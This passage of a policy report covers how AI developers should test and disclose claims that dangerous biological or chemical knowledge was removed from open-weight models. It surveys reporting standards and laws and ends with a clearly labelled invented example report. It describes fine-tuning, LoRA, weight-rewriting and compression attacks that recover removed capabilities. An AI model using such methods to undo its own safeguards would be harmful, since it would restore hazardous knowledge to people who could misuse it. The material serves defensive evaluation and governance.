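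The five mistakes that Qi and colleagues demonstrated in their re-tests of RepNoise and TAR can serve as a checklist:

1. Did the evaluators repeat each attack with different random seeds?
2. Did they also run it with standard, widely used software?
3. Did they vary the learning rate, its schedule and the number of weights trained?
4. Did they try several prompt formats?
5. Did they look for damage outside the usual benchmarks?

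Qi and colleagues also ask developers to specify whether a defense should withstand harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users, a limited set of attacks, or any attack at all. Their questions suit claims of tamper resistance but are less useful for claims that information is absent, because none of the five covers a control to show how much the model learned from the attack itself.

Xu and colleagues' September 2026 survey sets out fuller reporting requirements. Before testing, developers should specify what they want to remove, which model versions they will compare and what access the evaluators have. They should also show beforehand that the original model had the knowledge, and set the success thresholds, attack budgets and dates of later tests. The survey sorts the evidence into six kinds, which the table applies to a removal claim.

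| Kind of evidence | Question for a removal claim |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much of the dangerous knowledge can the treated model still show? |
| Specificity | Does it still know harmless facts close to the removed subject? |
| Utility | Has it kept its general abilities? |
| Robustness | What comes back under attack? |
| Persistence | Does the removal last through later changes to the model? |
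| Completeness | Did the evaluators check every source of the information, including search tools and stored documents? |

In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that researchers test efficacy and utility widely but persistence and completeness much less. Persistence matters for open-weight models because users often compress them to run on smaller machines, and the survey cites evidence that compression can bring back unlearned knowledge.

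The survey also recommends that developers report failed tests separately from tests that were not run. Suppose there are five equally important routes to the dangerous knowledge, and evaluators test four and find three closed. Test coverage is 4/5, or 80%, and pass coverage is 3/5, or 60%. If the developer reports only that three of the five routes are closed, readers can't tell whether each of the other two failed its test or was not tested. These percentages have the same weakness as TAR's average over 28 attacks, because an evaluator can change them by splitting one route into several.

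### A claim inventory for conference papers

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, make this kind of disclosure compulsory. Authors would list every claim they make about the safety of a highly capable model. For each claim, they would describe the version they tested, the test setting, the active safeguards and the main uncertainties, and assign the claim to one of three tiers.

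| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only, not a conclusion that the model is safe to release |

The unfiltered twin of a powerful filtered model would usually belong in the controlled tier, because publishing it would release the capability that the filtered model lacks. If the developer refused to show the twin even to the panel, the paper could still mention that the developer had filtered its data, but it could not use the filter's supposed effect to argue that the model was below a danger threshold. This rule is sensible for removal claims because it lets a developer keep its secrets if it accepts a weaker conclusion.

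The proposal explicitly covers claims that a safeguard is adequate or that a dangerous capability is absent. However, it is mainly about frontier models, which it defines partly by a training budget of more than 10²⁵ operations. Most removal research uses much smaller models. By the usual approximation, training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

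which is about 440 times less. A paper on a smaller model also falls under the proposal if it reports any test of how much the model would help someone build a weapon. WMDP measures related knowledge, not such help, so reviewers could disagree about whether a typical unlearning paper qualifies.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with five questions on the conference's existing checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and government AI institute staff would review confidential evidence for at most five papers. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how far outsiders could check them, and authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith would face rejection.

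A conference can impose these rules only on people who submit papers, but OpenAI and Moonshot described their data removal in documents they published themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because they want the credibility of peer review. That may be true of new methods, but a company doesn't need peer review to announce that it has filtered its data when it releases a model.

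### STREAM and the reporting of test results

*STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) is the most detailed standard for model reports. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared that performance with, and how they interpreted the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

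The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They had five people grade two recent model reports with a near-final version to see whether different readers would reach similar scores, and then clarified the wording. They also tried the scoring on several other reports. These trials tested the standard, not the quality of the companies' reporting.

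Several criteria would improve removal claims by requiring developers to report the exact version they tested, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Developers would also have to describe what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and any notable disagreement with it. Only information in the report itself counts, so the gpt-oss card would get no credit for the experts' score on long written answers, which OpenAI gave in its companion paper.

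McCaslin and colleagues' reporting criteria don't cover what the developer removed from the training data, how a model without the intervention scored or how much fine-tuning the evaluators tried. The closest criterion covers results under alternative testing conditions. A developer could get full marks for reporting a test of a filtered model without giving any evidence that the filter had an effect. McCaslin and colleagues state that they assess the quality of reporting, not of the tests or the model.

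One of their examples would also need to change for a treated model. In it, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a fairly easy test is strong evidence that a capability is missing. That is reasonable for an ordinary model, but the RMU version of Zephyr scored about 31% on WMDP biology while keeping most of the knowledge. A developer who has tried to remove a capability should apply the threshold to the model's score after an attack.

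### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a longer template for the documents that accompany open-weight models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, they examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy. A model's popularity barely predicted how thoroughly its card covered safety.

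The search also found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards. This figure probably overstates how many developers discuss weapons, because the search terms for that category included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card advertising "multilingual capabilities" would count.

Some of the template's fields fit removal claims well. In them, developers report whether their tests confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, how much effort the bypass took and what they did not test. The template also includes a warning that the safety properties apply only to the released checkpoint, not to versions that users train further.

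The template deals mainly with a model's ancestry and behavior. It covers whether the developer filtered synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, but not whether the developer removed dangerous documents from the ordinary pretraining data. Numerical results are optional. A developer could therefore complete the whole template without supporting a removal claim. In the field for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, developers should name only the class of attack when the subject is dangerous.

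### What the law requires

Chae and colleagues summarize the main duties under the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The table combines their summary with one by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

| Rule | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | All, with an exemption for many models under free and open-source licenses | Give technical documentation to companies that build on the model |
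| EU, models with systemic risk | Open or closed; the law presumes this status above 10²⁵ training operations | Provide the documentation, evaluate and attack-test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, from developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |

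The EU duties have applied since August 2025 and the California law since January 2026. Companies can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is not a separate law. The code includes a standard form for documenting a model and its training data.

None of the duties in these accounts specifically concerns removal claims. If a company covered by the rules relied on a data filter to keep risk low, it would presumably have to mention the filter when describing its safeguards. But nothing in the table requires the company to train an unfiltered model for comparison, attack the filtered model with a stated budget or publish the worst result.

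Many open-weight models also fall below the thresholds. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If the chips ran at the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a quarter of the EU threshold. Even at the chips' maximum speed, the total would be only about 7.6 × 10²⁴. Chae and colleagues conclude that SB 53 doesn't apply to most open-weight models, since they know of only a few models above its threshold, all of them closed.

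### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues addresses the problem more directly than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in November 2026 with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They advise developers to require tests under hostile fine-tuning before releasing weights, and to give auditors full access to the model. They also recommend testing other changes a user might make, such as compressing the model, deleting some of its weights or merging it with another.

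The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones according to the remaining risk. A release can be in the green zone only if that risk is acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. Developers should report greater uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. They should also repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data or methods.

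Tse and colleagues acknowledge the limits of both unlearning and filtering. They also write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This is strictly true, but a user can still teach the model the missing material.

The framework calls for detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, but it doesn't list the figures needed to support a removal claim. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-related data selection in Z.AI's own documents for GLM-4.5, and a list of required figures would make such gaps obvious.

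### Objections and replies

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that its burden outweighs its benefits. Chae and colleagues cite research showing that privacy notices and nutrition labels often fail to inform their intended readers, but they reply that model cards have readers with more expertise and that companies that disclose too little voluntarily may face stricter regulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that deciding whether their rules apply would take authors minutes and completing an inventory would take several hours. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria.

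These replies address the effort of writing, but the experiments needed to support a removal claim are a larger burden. Training a second gpt-oss on unfiltered data would cost about $8.4 million in computing, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that even their retraining test is expensive compared with an ordinary benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, so a standard like theirs will not make companies train comparison models. The best answer to the cost objection is to let developers make a narrower claim. A company that can't afford a comparison model can report what it filtered and how its model scored, without saying how much of the score is due to the filter.

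Disclosure can also help attackers. Under STREAM, a developer can leave a hazardous detail out of the public report without losing credit if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body. Vishwarupe and colleagues would use their confidential panel in a similar way. They admit that there are few qualified reviewers and that some have ties to the companies. They would therefore limit panel members to three-year terms, log their access to evidence and exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years. Because few people work on capability removal, the exclusion rule could leave few reviewers who know the methods well.

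A third worry is that developers will fill in forms without learning or revealing anything. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Chae and colleagues mention "safetywashing", in which a company reports measures that do little for safety, and argue that selective disclosure is harder when a model's card, use policy and license must be consistent. Requiring consistency would help little with removal claims, because all three documents could repeat the same untested statement. Developers would find it harder to meet a requirement for a specific number, such as the untreated model's score after the same attack, without either running the test or lying.

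Large laboratories can absorb these costs more easily than small ones, and Chae and colleagues list harm to competition among the possible effects of mandatory disclosure. They argue that a voluntary system lets developers match the effort to the risk. The legal thresholds also exempt most small developers, and researchers who work with small models can train a twin fairly cheaply. But the NeurIPS proposal would disadvantage large companies, because they are more likely to hold evidence that they won't show anyone, which would weaken their claims.

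### A worked report for an invented model

The developer in this example trained an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on data that excluded documents on dangerous virology. The developer also trained an otherwise identical model on the same amount of unfiltered text. All the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Without an attack, the filtered model scores near chance on our virology test. After each fine-tuning attack we tried within the budget below, it scored at least 10 points lower than the unfiltered model after the same attack. |
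| Not claimed | That the weights contain no dangerous knowledge, or that the model can't use virology text supplied by a user |
| Threat model | Someone who has the weights, public biology papers and rented chips, but not the list of removed documents |
| Attack families | Hostile prompts; fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers; LoRA fine-tuning on the same papers; fine-tuning on harmless text; rewriting the weights without changing the outputs, then fine-tuning them all on biology papers |
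| Budget for each fine-tuning run | 5,000 steps of 32 passages, or 320 million tokens; about $44 |
| Seeds and settings | 5 seeds and 4 learning rates for each of the 4 fine-tuning families, or 80 runs per model; about $3,500 per model |
| Filter | Removed 6.2% of all documents; missed 4% of the dangerous ones in a labeled sample |
| Side effects | MMLU average 55.1%, compared with 55.4% for the unfiltered model; college biology 52% and 54%; virology 31% and 49%; both models refused or garbled 2% of harmless biology questions |
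| Available to anyone | Filtered model, training code and scores from all 160 runs |
| Available to vetted testers | Unfiltered model, attack code and attack data |
| Withheld | List of removed documents |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; compressed or merged versions; longer fine-tuning; help given to real novices; a second pair of models trained from scratch |

The cost per run comes from the same formula, chip speed and price as the estimate for the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

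The next table gives the highest score from each family as a percentage of correct answers. The evaluators picked the best run using 400 questions and scored it on 800 others. They used separate questions because the highest of 80 scores would otherwise partly reflect luck.

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26 | 58 |
| Hostile prompts | 31 | 60 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 27 | 58 |
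| LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers | 41 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on biology papers | 44 | 63 |
| Rewriting, then fine-tuning all weights | 49 | 64 |
| Relevant paper supplied in the prompt | 81 | 82 |

The worst result for the claim is 49%, compared with 64% for the unfiltered model. Measured from the guessing level of 25%, the attack brought the filtered model to

(49 − 25) / (64 − 25) = 62%

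of the margin that the unfiltered model reached. With 800 questions, and treating the two scores as independent, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.8 points. The result therefore only just supports the claim of a 10-point gap, which the developer had fixed before testing, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

The developer doesn't claim that the model stays near chance under hostile prompts, because 31% is clearly above guessing. It also reports the last row as a failure, since the filter made almost no difference once a user supplied the relevant paper.

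Outsiders can tell from this report what would prove the claim wrong. If a $40 run within the threat model brought the filtered model to 60%, while the same attack left the unfiltered one at 64%, the developer would have to withdraw the claim about fine-tuning. If the run cost $4,000, the claim would stand, and the developer could add the result to the report as the effect of a larger budget.
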